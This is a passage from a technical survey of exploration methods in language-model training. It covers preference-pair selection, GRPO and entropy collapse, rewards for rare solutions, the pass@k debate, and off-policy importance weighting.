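The table shows results after three rounds of training. The first two columns give win rates, computed with the preference model used in training, on prompts like those in training and on more general prompts. The last column gives scores on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. POPO is an earlier method with a similar exploration term but no measure of past coverage.

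| Method | Prompts like those in training | General prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 |

DEPO's lead over POPO ranges from 0.4 points on general prompts, which is within the reported variation of roughly half a point, to nearly 1.5 points on AlpacaEval. The results also depend on tuning. DEPO's first figure drops to 72.2 with a tenth of the chosen weight on the exploration term and to 72.4 with twice that weight, about the same as DPO's. The small size of the exploration bonus also casts doubt on whether the measure of coverage produced the gains. In the practical version, the bonus goes inside the Bradley–Terry curve and is typically about 0.02, so it changes how strongly training promotes a response by less than 2%.

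The researchers also varied where the compared responses came from. When both came from the current policy, the win rate on general prompts was 92.5, against 91.7 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference model. The average reward was also much higher. This fits Li and Yan's second example, in which a learner gains little from comparisons with a weak reference model. The trap in their first example didn't appear, though a model that still gives a wide range of responses is less likely to fall into it.

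### Choosing which pair to judge

A developer can also leave the language model's objective alone and choose more carefully which of its responses to have judged. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters and 200,000 varied training prompts, covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. They compared four algorithms:

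- Offline training collects all the comparisons from the starting model, fits a reward model once and then trains the language model.
- Periodic training repeats this after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons. It refits both models to all the data so far and uses the newest language model to generate the next responses.
- Online training updates both models after every batch. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 candidates, and the judge sees two of them picked at random.
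- Information-directed exploration works like online training, but picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

To measure this uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model. The heads start from different random settings and learn from the same comparisons, so their predictions tend to be similar where the data is informative and to differ elsewhere. The 16 candidates form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm chooses the pair for which these predictions vary most. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 50%, it is 0. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but in the second every head predicts that the responses are about equally good, so a judgement would provide little new information.

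One of the test prompts asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Before training, the pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Information-directed sampling, described earlier, inspired the approach, but the algorithm doesn't weigh information against the reward it gives up, because getting a poor response judged carries no greater penalty than getting a good one judged.

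This rule also deals with the fault in Li and Yan's first example, where optimism led the learner to choose responses that were uncertain relative to the baseline and then compare them with each other. The DeepMind algorithm measures uncertainty about the comparison it will request. If the 16 candidates include a usual one, the algorithm can pair it with an unusual one.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to reach the same win rate against the starting model as offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

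### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The tenfold figure combines the benefits of fresh sampling and of choosing pairs. Unlike offline training, online training draws responses from the current model, but it also uses the reward model to pick the best and worst of the 16 candidates for its updates. It adds a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for every response. Without the nudge, earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches. The difference between offline and online training is therefore an upper estimate of what fresh sampling alone contributes.

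Online training and information-directed exploration make a cleaner comparison because both use fresh samples, the nudge and 16 candidates. They differ mainly in whether the judged pair is random or chosen. Their reward models also differ slightly, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more elaborate design didn't improve the other algorithms. Information-directed exploration did better, so choosing pairs helps in itself. The researchers describe both contributions as enormous, but give a multiple only for the two together.

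In the experiment, a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, took the place of human judges. It drew its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, the same formula the learner fitted, whereas real judges may be inconsistent in ways the formula doesn't allow. The same reward model also scored the finished models, so if it has flaws, a faster learner will pick them up faster too, and this will raise its win rate.

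Extrapolating from fitted curves, the researchers also project that their algorithm with a million comparisons would match offline training with a billion, a thousandfold gain. In the experiment, offline training needed more than 200,000 comparisons, and a billion is 5,000 times that figure. The curves assume that both algorithms' win rates eventually approach 100%, at different rates. If performance instead grew in proportion to √(ln M), the simplest form of Aouad and colleagues' law, a tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons would become about 25-fold at a million. That law doesn't cover comparisons chosen in response to earlier results, so 25 isn't a better forecast than 1,000, but the difference shows that data from a limited range can support very different projections.

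A more basic limit is that every candidate comes from the current language model, so choosing among samples makes better use of the variety the model still has but cannot add to it. The reference model gives the worked example discussed earlier 1% of the time. Two random samples include one 2% of the time and 16 samples do so 15% of the time, so an algorithm that always picks it out of 16 can have it judged seven times as often. If training has reduced its probability to one in 100,000, even 16 samples include it only about once in 6,000 prompts. The algorithm also draws each word or piece of a word from the model's five most probable options, so a response that needs a less probable one at any point can never appear.

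The heads have a similar limit because they share all but the final layers of the reward model. If the shared layers don't distinguish between two responses, all 100 heads may agree only because they rely on those layers.

### Whether varied prompts are enough

Two theoretical results support greedy training on comparisons. Neither relies on the wide variety of prompts that language models see, whereas some greedy clinics corrected their own mistakes because of covariate diversity among their patients.

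Wu and colleagues proved that regret, measured with the KL penalty included, grows only logarithmically when the learner acts on its current estimates without adding optimism or pessimism. This is because the penalty limits how far a response's probability can fall. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward function gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference model. With β = 0.5, a response that starts at 1% can't fall below about 0.14%, so even a badly underrated response keeps being sampled. Their algorithm also draws one response in every pair from the reference model, a form of forced exploration.

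This protection weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. With β = 0.05, the probability of the same response can fall to about one in 50 billion, and Wu and colleagues' bound on regret grows in proportion to e^(1/β). Li and Yan note that the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, were between 0.01 and 0.02, although its rewards were on a different scale.

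Kang obtained a stronger result by judging only the response that the reward model ranks first. Under his assumptions, the total regret of these top choices stays below a fixed bound however long training continues. He assumes, for example, that the best response beats all others by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers. This is implausible for free text, where changing a comma produces a different response of almost equal value. The guarantee also covers only responses that the reference model can already produce.

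Zhang and colleagues come closest to a result about variety. Their analysis of DEPO includes a diversity condition, which requires comparisons to cover every direction in feature space by at least γ. They consider this plausible when prompts are varied. Under this condition, the main term of their regret bound changes from d√T to √(dT/γ), where d is the number of features. But they also assume that each ψ has length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d and the new term is never smaller than the old one, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that diversity helps, and DEPO explores deliberately in any case.

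The DeepMind experiment offers some indirect evidence that varied prompts don't make it redundant to choose pairs deliberately, at least for the speed of learning. All four algorithms saw the same varied prompts, and choosing pairs still beat picking them at random. The experiment doesn't show whether random pairs would eventually have led to the same result.

Bastani and colleagues' theory suggests which mistakes varied prompts could correct, though applying it to language models is an inference, not an experimental finding. Suppose people prefer long answers to complicated questions and short answers to simple ones, and the reward model has this backwards. The language model will then give long answers to simple questions, people will reject them, and the reward model can correct its view of both kinds of question. But suppose people value an admission of uncertainty on every kind of prompt,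 and the reward model always underrates it. Training will make such admissions rare everywhere, so medical, legal and historical questions will all fail to produce the comparisons that would reveal the mistake. More kinds of prompt won't help unless the model admits uncertainty on some of them or the developer adds such responses to the comparisons.

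## Language models trained on automatically checked answers, from 2024

Every human comparison takes someone's time, so a kind of response whose score is too low may go a long time without the judgement that would correct it. Where answers are either right or wrong, a program can do the scoring instead. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the main examples of these verifiable rewards. A program can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and it comes only at the end.

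Unlike a clinic treating a patient, a developer with an automatic checker can retry a prompt as often as needed and score any written response. But there are too many possible responses to check them all, and if nobody knows how to solve the problem, nobody can say which one to check. The model in training therefore determines which responses the checker scores, and every update changes that selection.

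### Learning from a group of attempts

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and the checker scores them all. The algorithm then gives each response an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\delta}$$

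where r_i is the response's reward, r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model to make every token of the correct responses more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, point out that this network is typically about as large as the language model, and GRPO avoids it by using the group's average. They write the quantity that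 GRPO maximises for each token as

$$\min\left(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

minus a KL penalty, which many developers leave out. Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, so it is an importance weight for slightly stale samples. Clipping removes any incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a factor of 1 + ε before the model writes new responses. With ε = 0.2, a token at 60% can rise to 72%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

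If all the responses in a group fail, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. The model then learns nothing from the group's rewards, and the same is true if all the responses succeed. The table shows how often a group of 16 contains at least one success.

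| Success rate of one response | Chance of a success among 16 | Groups needed for the first success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |

If a training run uses each problem ten times, a problem with a success rate of 0.01% has only a 1.6% chance of producing even one success. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them.

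This differs from the greedy clinic, which gave up on B because B had failed. A group of responses that all fail leaves the model roughly unchanged, but a rare method can become less likely when a common one succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 20% of its responses and by another in 1%. The second method will be absent from 85% of groups of 16 responses. In those groups, successes with the first method raise its probability relative to the second, although both methods would receive full marks.

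### Entropy collapse

Researchers measure the variety of a model's output by its entropy, averaged over the tokens it writes. For one token, this is

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

which is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it is evenly split between two. During training on verifiable rewards, entropy usually falls early and steeply, and after this entropy collapse the model produces few alternatives.

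Cui and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found this pattern in eleven open models from four families, which they trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After the first twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple formula fitted the relation between performance R and entropy:

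$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where a and b depend on the model and the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and stops at b − a when entropy reaches 0. Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and the entropy starts at 0.3. The model then begins with a score of about 22.5% and cannot get past 40%. When its entropy has fallen by 73%, it scores about 36%, which is 76% of the way, as in the experiments.

The formula describes runs in which nobody tried to keep the entropy up, so b − a isn't a limit on every kind of training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a family of curves that includes this one from a model in which training only moves probability among a fixed set of strategies. In that model, performance stops rising once the best strategy has all the probability, but a method that adds strategies could raise it further.

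Entropy falls because models tend to succeed with what they already do most. An update changes the entropy by roughly minus the step size times the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. If likely tokens also tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training under four algorithms. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested the approximation on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 runs. The approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change correctly for 42 pairs, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

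The exception is a model whose better methods start out rare. If it starts out using the better of two methods 10% of the time, training first raises the entropy over methods from 0.33 to 0.69, when it uses both equally often, and then lowers it towards 0.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes narrows the range of outputs, the narrower range contains fewer new successes, and the next update reinforces an even smaller range. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, delays this narrowing but doesn't prevent it.

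The collapse can occur even in a bandit problem. Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, tested 50 actions whose advantages formed three separate peaks. With the KL penalty they added, the best policy would in theory spread its probability over all three peaks, but GRPO put almost all of it on a single action. The collapse can therefore come from the way the algorithm learns as well as from the objective. Their method stops raising a response's probability once the increase matches its advantage, and it recovered all three peaks. It averaged 40.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for GRPO.

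Cui and colleagues' remedy restrains updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a page from a software library for this kind of training, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Other teams' results with one version, KL-Cov, are mixed. It beat GRPO by 1.2 points in Li and Li's mathematics tests, but *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found it 1.9 points worse on a 7-billion-parameter model. Both teams were comparing it with their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it well.

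### Why a plain entropy bonus fails on long answers

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is to add a bonus proportional to the entropy. This works in video games, where a player has perhaps ten moves and can recover from most mistakes. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense at any given point. If a bonus raises the probability of each of 100,000 bad tokens by one in 100 million, the total chance of a bad token rises by 0.1 percentage points.

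Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, show how the risk of a bad token grows with the number of tokens generated. If the chance of a bad token is ε at each step, the chance of generating T tokens without one is (1 − ε)^T.

| Chance of a bad token at each step | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

The formula assumes that one bad token ruins the answer, so a model that can notice and correct its mistakes would do better than it predicts. But the experiments show the predicted pattern. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with different limits on answer length. Small entropy bonuses improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced it when the limit was 4,096 or more. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to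 reach a target, the largest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 points with a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points with a limit of 512. The second drop was nearly all the accuracy that ordinary training achieved.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues make a related argument about vocabulary size. One 7-billion-parameter model has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, but at a typical step fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million. The entropy formula attaches its largest factors to the rest, at every token of the answer. They acknowledge that this is only a diagnostic, since the actual update also depends on how the parameters affect each probability. In a standard output layer, the push on a token's score is also proportional to the token's own probability, so the push on any one very unlikely token is far weaker than these factors suggest. The length experiments are better evidence than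 this argument.

Huang and colleagues keep the bonus but apply it only to plausible tokens, either the two most likely ones or the smallest set with a combined probability of 99%. They report better results on mathematics, Countdown and human preferences than with ordinary training or the plain bonus. Restricting the bonus preserves choices the model already considers likely, but the two-token version does not help a good token ranked third.

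Hu, Zhang and colleagues seek variety between whole answers instead. In each group of 16 responses, half answer the ordinary prompt and half answer the same prompt with a random number from 1 to 10 attached. Training encourages a little more entropy on the ordinary prompts and less on the numbered prompts. The model can then associate different numbers with different approaches and write each answer with less randomness. After training, it receives the ordinary prompt.

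This method improved average accuracy over GRPO by 0.2 to 4.0 points on four models. Some of the results are based on few answers. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so with eight attempts at each, a gain of 4.2 points is ten more correct answers out of 240. Most of the results measure single-attempt accuracy, which can improve without the model solving a wider range of problems.

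### Rewarding different solutions

Some developers add a bonus for rare outcomes. In mathematics, final answers are short enough that developers can count how often a model gives each one. If a model has answered 12 to a problem 400 times and 15 only four times, a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the answer's count, is 0.05 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. Other bonuses favour responses that produce unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the model, much as DEPO favoured unfamiliar comparisons. Such bonuses can give responses different rewards even when all of them fail, so the model can learn from a group that would otherwise have zero advantage. However, most rare answers are wrong, and Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that exploration bonuses need careful balancing against the reward for being right.

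Li and colleagues added an optimism term similar to XPO's to both GRPO and iterative DPO. They report gains of 1.0–1.3% over the strongest alternatives on three reasoning benchmarks.

A stricter approach gives extra weight to unusual solutions only if they are correct. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a larger language model sort eight responses to each problem by their basic method. They divided each response's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of responses that used the same method and α is between 0 and 1.

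Suppose seven of the eight responses solve an equation with the quadratic formula, three of them correctly, and the eighth factorises it correctly. Half the group is right, so the advantages are 1 and −1. With α = 1, each correct use of the formula counts for 1/7, while the factorisation still counts for 1. The same division applies to failures. If the factorisation had contained a slip, three of the eight responses would have been right, and its advantage would have been −0.77, while each failed use of the formula would have counted for −0.11. The method therefore helps a rare strategy that succeeds on its first appearance but penalises one that fails, and the greedy clinic was misled by the same kind of early bad luck.

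The researchers judged the results by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The table gives the average pass@k over all values of k from 1 to 256 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Extra weight on rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
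| Olympiad physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medical cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

By this measure, ordinary training made the model worse on three of the four tests. Weighting rare solutions undid the loss on all three and clearly improved on the starting model on two. On a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the method beat two other remedies for collapse by only 0.003 to 0.016 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 0.004 to 0.013 in physics.

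Developers can also train for pass@k directly. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. Training for pass@8 therefore favors progress on hard problems over further improvement on problems that the model already solves often enough.

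This training can be very noisy. One earlier method credits each response with its improvement over the best of k − 1 others. That credit is never negative, so training can make mediocre responses more likely just because the model sampled them. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline that makes the credits in each group of responses sum to zero. This reduced the variance of the updates by 77.4% on a 3-billion-parameter model. Average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks improved by 2.4% over the earlier method on that model and by 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter one. The model still learns nothing from a group with no correct answer, whatever the value of k.

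### Easier starting points

When every attempt fails, a developer can make success more likely by starting with simpler problems, giving credit for partial solutions or supplying part of the method. Cai and colleagues combined problem selection with help from a stronger teacher model. They first drew 256 responses to each training problem to measure how many attempts the model needed to solve it. They then chose ten problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved at all, and trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to these. Next, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They went through these steps three times, measuring the model again at the start of each round.

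Average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This is a large effect for so few worked solutions. The new methods came from the teacher, so the result shows that a model can build on outside help, but it doesn't show that the model would have found those methods by itself. The approach also requires a teacher that can solve the problems, which the developers of the strongest models may not have.

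*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a model in stages on a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. The starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the family, it solved all 100. Given the 12,800 initial failures, the original success rate was probably below about 0.02%. At that rate, fewer than one in 250 groups of 16 attempts would have contained a complete solution, so ordinary GRPO would have had almost nothing to learn from.

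### New abilities or better odds

These results bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce before this training. They found that trained models solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt (pass@1), but that the base models solve more when each gets many attempts (pass@k for large k).

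An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 50% on 80 of them and lowers it to 0 on the other 20. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%. But with 32 or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained model, which can never solve more than 80. With 256 attempts, the base model solves practically all 100.

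Yue and colleagues found such crossings in mathematics, coding and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models also gave a high probability to the trained models' responses.

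Lucky guesses could explain part of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 hard school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. The coding results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass every test.

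The loss of entropy explained only part of the trained model's lower pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Drawing 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped only a little. A small KL penalty, which might be expected to preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k they tested.

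Later work supports much of this account. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested models on problems that their base models could not solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share, which the paper attributes to a failure of exploration rather than an inability to learn. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved after training but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. However, these were school-level problems, and the paper found that longer training produced a modest improvement in reasoning beyond better formatting.

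The strongest evidence on the other side comes from tasks where the base model almost always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that Liu and colleagues' ProRL (2025), a method of prolonged training, expanded what a model could do on puzzles with shapes made of letters. The Manufactoria result is clearer because the model went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving every puzzle. However, this required a special training sequence, and the test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles.

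Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any base model would eventually produce any solution given enough attempts. Raising the success rate from one in a million to one in two therefore adds no new possibility, but it makes the ability usable. On the present evidence, Yue and colleagues are right about ordinary training runs on small and medium-sized open models. The experiments with staged problems and teachers show that reinforcement learning can go further when something makes the first successes likely enough, and Yue and colleagues' results don't rule this out.

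### What the base model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, explain in theory why the base model matters so much. They measure its coverage by the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a response and the probability that the base model gives it:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

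C is the largest importance weight between the best policy and the base model. If the best policy nearly always gives a particular proof that the base model writes once in a million attempts, C is about a million.

They proved that any algorithm that can use the model only by sampling from it must, in the worst case, draw a number of responses proportional to the smaller of C and e^(R_max/β). R_max is the largest possible reward, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The exponential term appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base model. As in Li and Yan's first example, this term grows very quickly as β shrinks.

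The number of responses that need a score can be much smaller than the number generated. XPO's guarantee, for example, depends on the number of features that describe a response, not on C. A learner could in principle generate a million responses, discard those similar to ones already scored, and send only a few hundred to the checker. This helps when checking is slow, as with long programs or formal proofs, but the learner still has to generate all the responses.

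Foster and colleagues also proved that changing the training objective, as XPO does, isn't enough to keep both the number of scores and the computing time low. In their setting, an algorithm that explores only with the policies it is training can't always do both, even if coverage is good. Their own algorithm draws extra samples from the base model to find informative responses.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a simpler limit, which is that the usual algorithms can't make progress if the base model never gives a correct answer. Neither result rules out other sources of help. A teacher can supply a solution that the base model never samples, and partial credit changes which responses count as successes. Exploring step by step can also help, as it did in the row of 20 rooms, because a model that almost never gets a whole solution right may still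 get each step right fairly often. Foster and colleagues showed that, under further assumptions, the amount of search needed can depend on the coverage of single steps instead of whole responses. The learner must be able to return to a partial solution and continue from there, which is easy with text.

Exploration is much harder when a model acts on real systems, because an action can do irreversible harm. For example, an agent that tries a command on a live database may delete records that have no backup.

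## Logged data in training and evaluating language models, from 2024

Companies that run language models have plenty of logs from earlier models, which they could use to train or evaluate new ones. But the importance weights that corrected the clinic's log treat a whole response as one action, and a response can contain thousands of tokens.

### The weight of a thousand tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is a product too:

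$$w(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before token t. If a new model makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely than the old model did, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If each token is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. The models barely differ at any one token, yet the first response counts nearly 500 million times as much as the second.

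In most responses, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the log, assuming that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed. A standard deviation of 0.03 means that most ratios are within a few per cent of 1.

| Standard deviation per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
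|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.03 | 91% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

The difficulty is usually coverage rather than support. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a standard language model gives every possible response a positive probability. This is no longer true if a developer samples only from the few most likely tokens. Even with full support, a response with a probability of one in a trillion is very unlikely to appear in the log.

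### Training on an older copy's samples

Reinforcement learning routinely produces off-policy data. Generating long responses is slow, so developers often update the model several times on each batch, or have some processors generate responses while others train the model. As a result, the model trains on responses written by an earlier version of itself.

GRPO weights each token only by its own ratio. Suppose the updated model begins a response with a certain token twice as often as the old copy did, and the next token has a ratio of 1.1. The exact weight for the pair is 2.2, but GRPO gives the second token a weight of only 1.1, as if the updated model reached that point no more often than before. Clipping adds more bias by leaving some tokens out of the update.

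In July 2025 the Qwen team at Alibaba proposed group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which uses one length-normalised ratio for the whole response:

$$s(y\mid x)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The team argued that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. A response with a ratio of 1.01 at every token now gets a weight of 1.01. Averaging brings the ratios so close to 1 that the clipping limits have to be very tight, and the team set them at about 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. These limits still allow the exact weight of a long response to move much further from 1 than that of a short one, since a ratio of 1.0004 corresponds to an exact weight of about 1.5 for 1,000 tokens and about 55 for 10,000.

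The Qwen team reported more stable training than with GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. A small update can change which parts handle a token, which makes that token's ratio change sharply.

Developers can also truncate the weights at a maximum. Yao and colleagues recommended this in August 2025 for a mismatch between fast text-generation software and training software. The two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, so samples can be off-policy even before the first update.

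The table compares the weights before any clipping.

| Method | Every token ratio 1.01 | Every token ratio 0.99 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product | 21,000 | 0.00004 | None, but very noisy |
| Token ratios | 1.01 for each token | 0.99 for each token | Ignores changes elsewhere in the response |
| GSPO | 1.01 | 0.99 | Removes most of the correction |
| Product truncated at 2 | 2 | 0.00004 | Undercounts responses the new model favours |

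These compromises leave the training data closer to the old copy's behaviour than to the new one's, which does little harm while the two are similar. Noukhovitch and colleagues reported in 2024 that an 8-billion-parameter model trained about 40% faster, with no loss of final performance, when it trained on slightly stale responses while new ones were being generated. In tests of AReaL, a training system released in 2025, responses up to eight versions old caused little loss, provided that the objective distinguished the copy that wrote a response from the copy used to limit the update. Later that year, Zheng, Zhao and Chen reported stable training on responses at least 256 updates old after they replaced ordinary clipping with a limit on how much the importance weights vary.

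Updates differ in size, so these numbers conflict less than they seem to. By the arithmetic above, 256 updates that together change token ratios by 1% leave most of a log of 1,000-token responses usable, while a single update that changes them by 10% makes the log unusable. A developer can therefore judge a log better by the spread of the ratios than by the age of the samples.

### Refitting the reward model

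A language model in training also moves away from the responses that its reward model learned from. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons instead of buying new ones. A comparison between responses a and b gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\pi_1(b\mid x)}$$

where π_1 is the model that wrote both responses and π is the current one. The judge's choice drops out, because a person's preference between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

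With plenty of data, reweighting matters only if the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose answers have 50, 100 or 150 words, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the reward model can only fit a straight line relating reward to length. For simplicity, it is fitted directly to the rewards. The starting model writes the three lengths 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The best-fitting line rises by a third of a point for every 50 words, so training lengthens the answers. Once the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, most answers are too long, but the old line still gives longer answers higher scores. Weighting the old data by 1/6, 1 and 6 to match the new shares produces a line that falls by a third of a point for every 50 words, without requiring new judgements.

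Large weights make the guarantee weak for text. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the refitted model's error is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A largest weight of 21,000 would therefore require about 440 million times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 to give the same bound.

In their language experiments, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and made the current model the new reference for the KL penalty. A large reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. In tests on summarising Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%, while computing time rose by 19%.

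The weights probably produced little of this gain. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues limited each weight to 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. A comparison could therefore count for at most 1.0023 times its normal amount, and one with an original weight of 0.00004 still counted for 0.99 times that amount. Only comparisons that the current model would almost never produce lost much influence.

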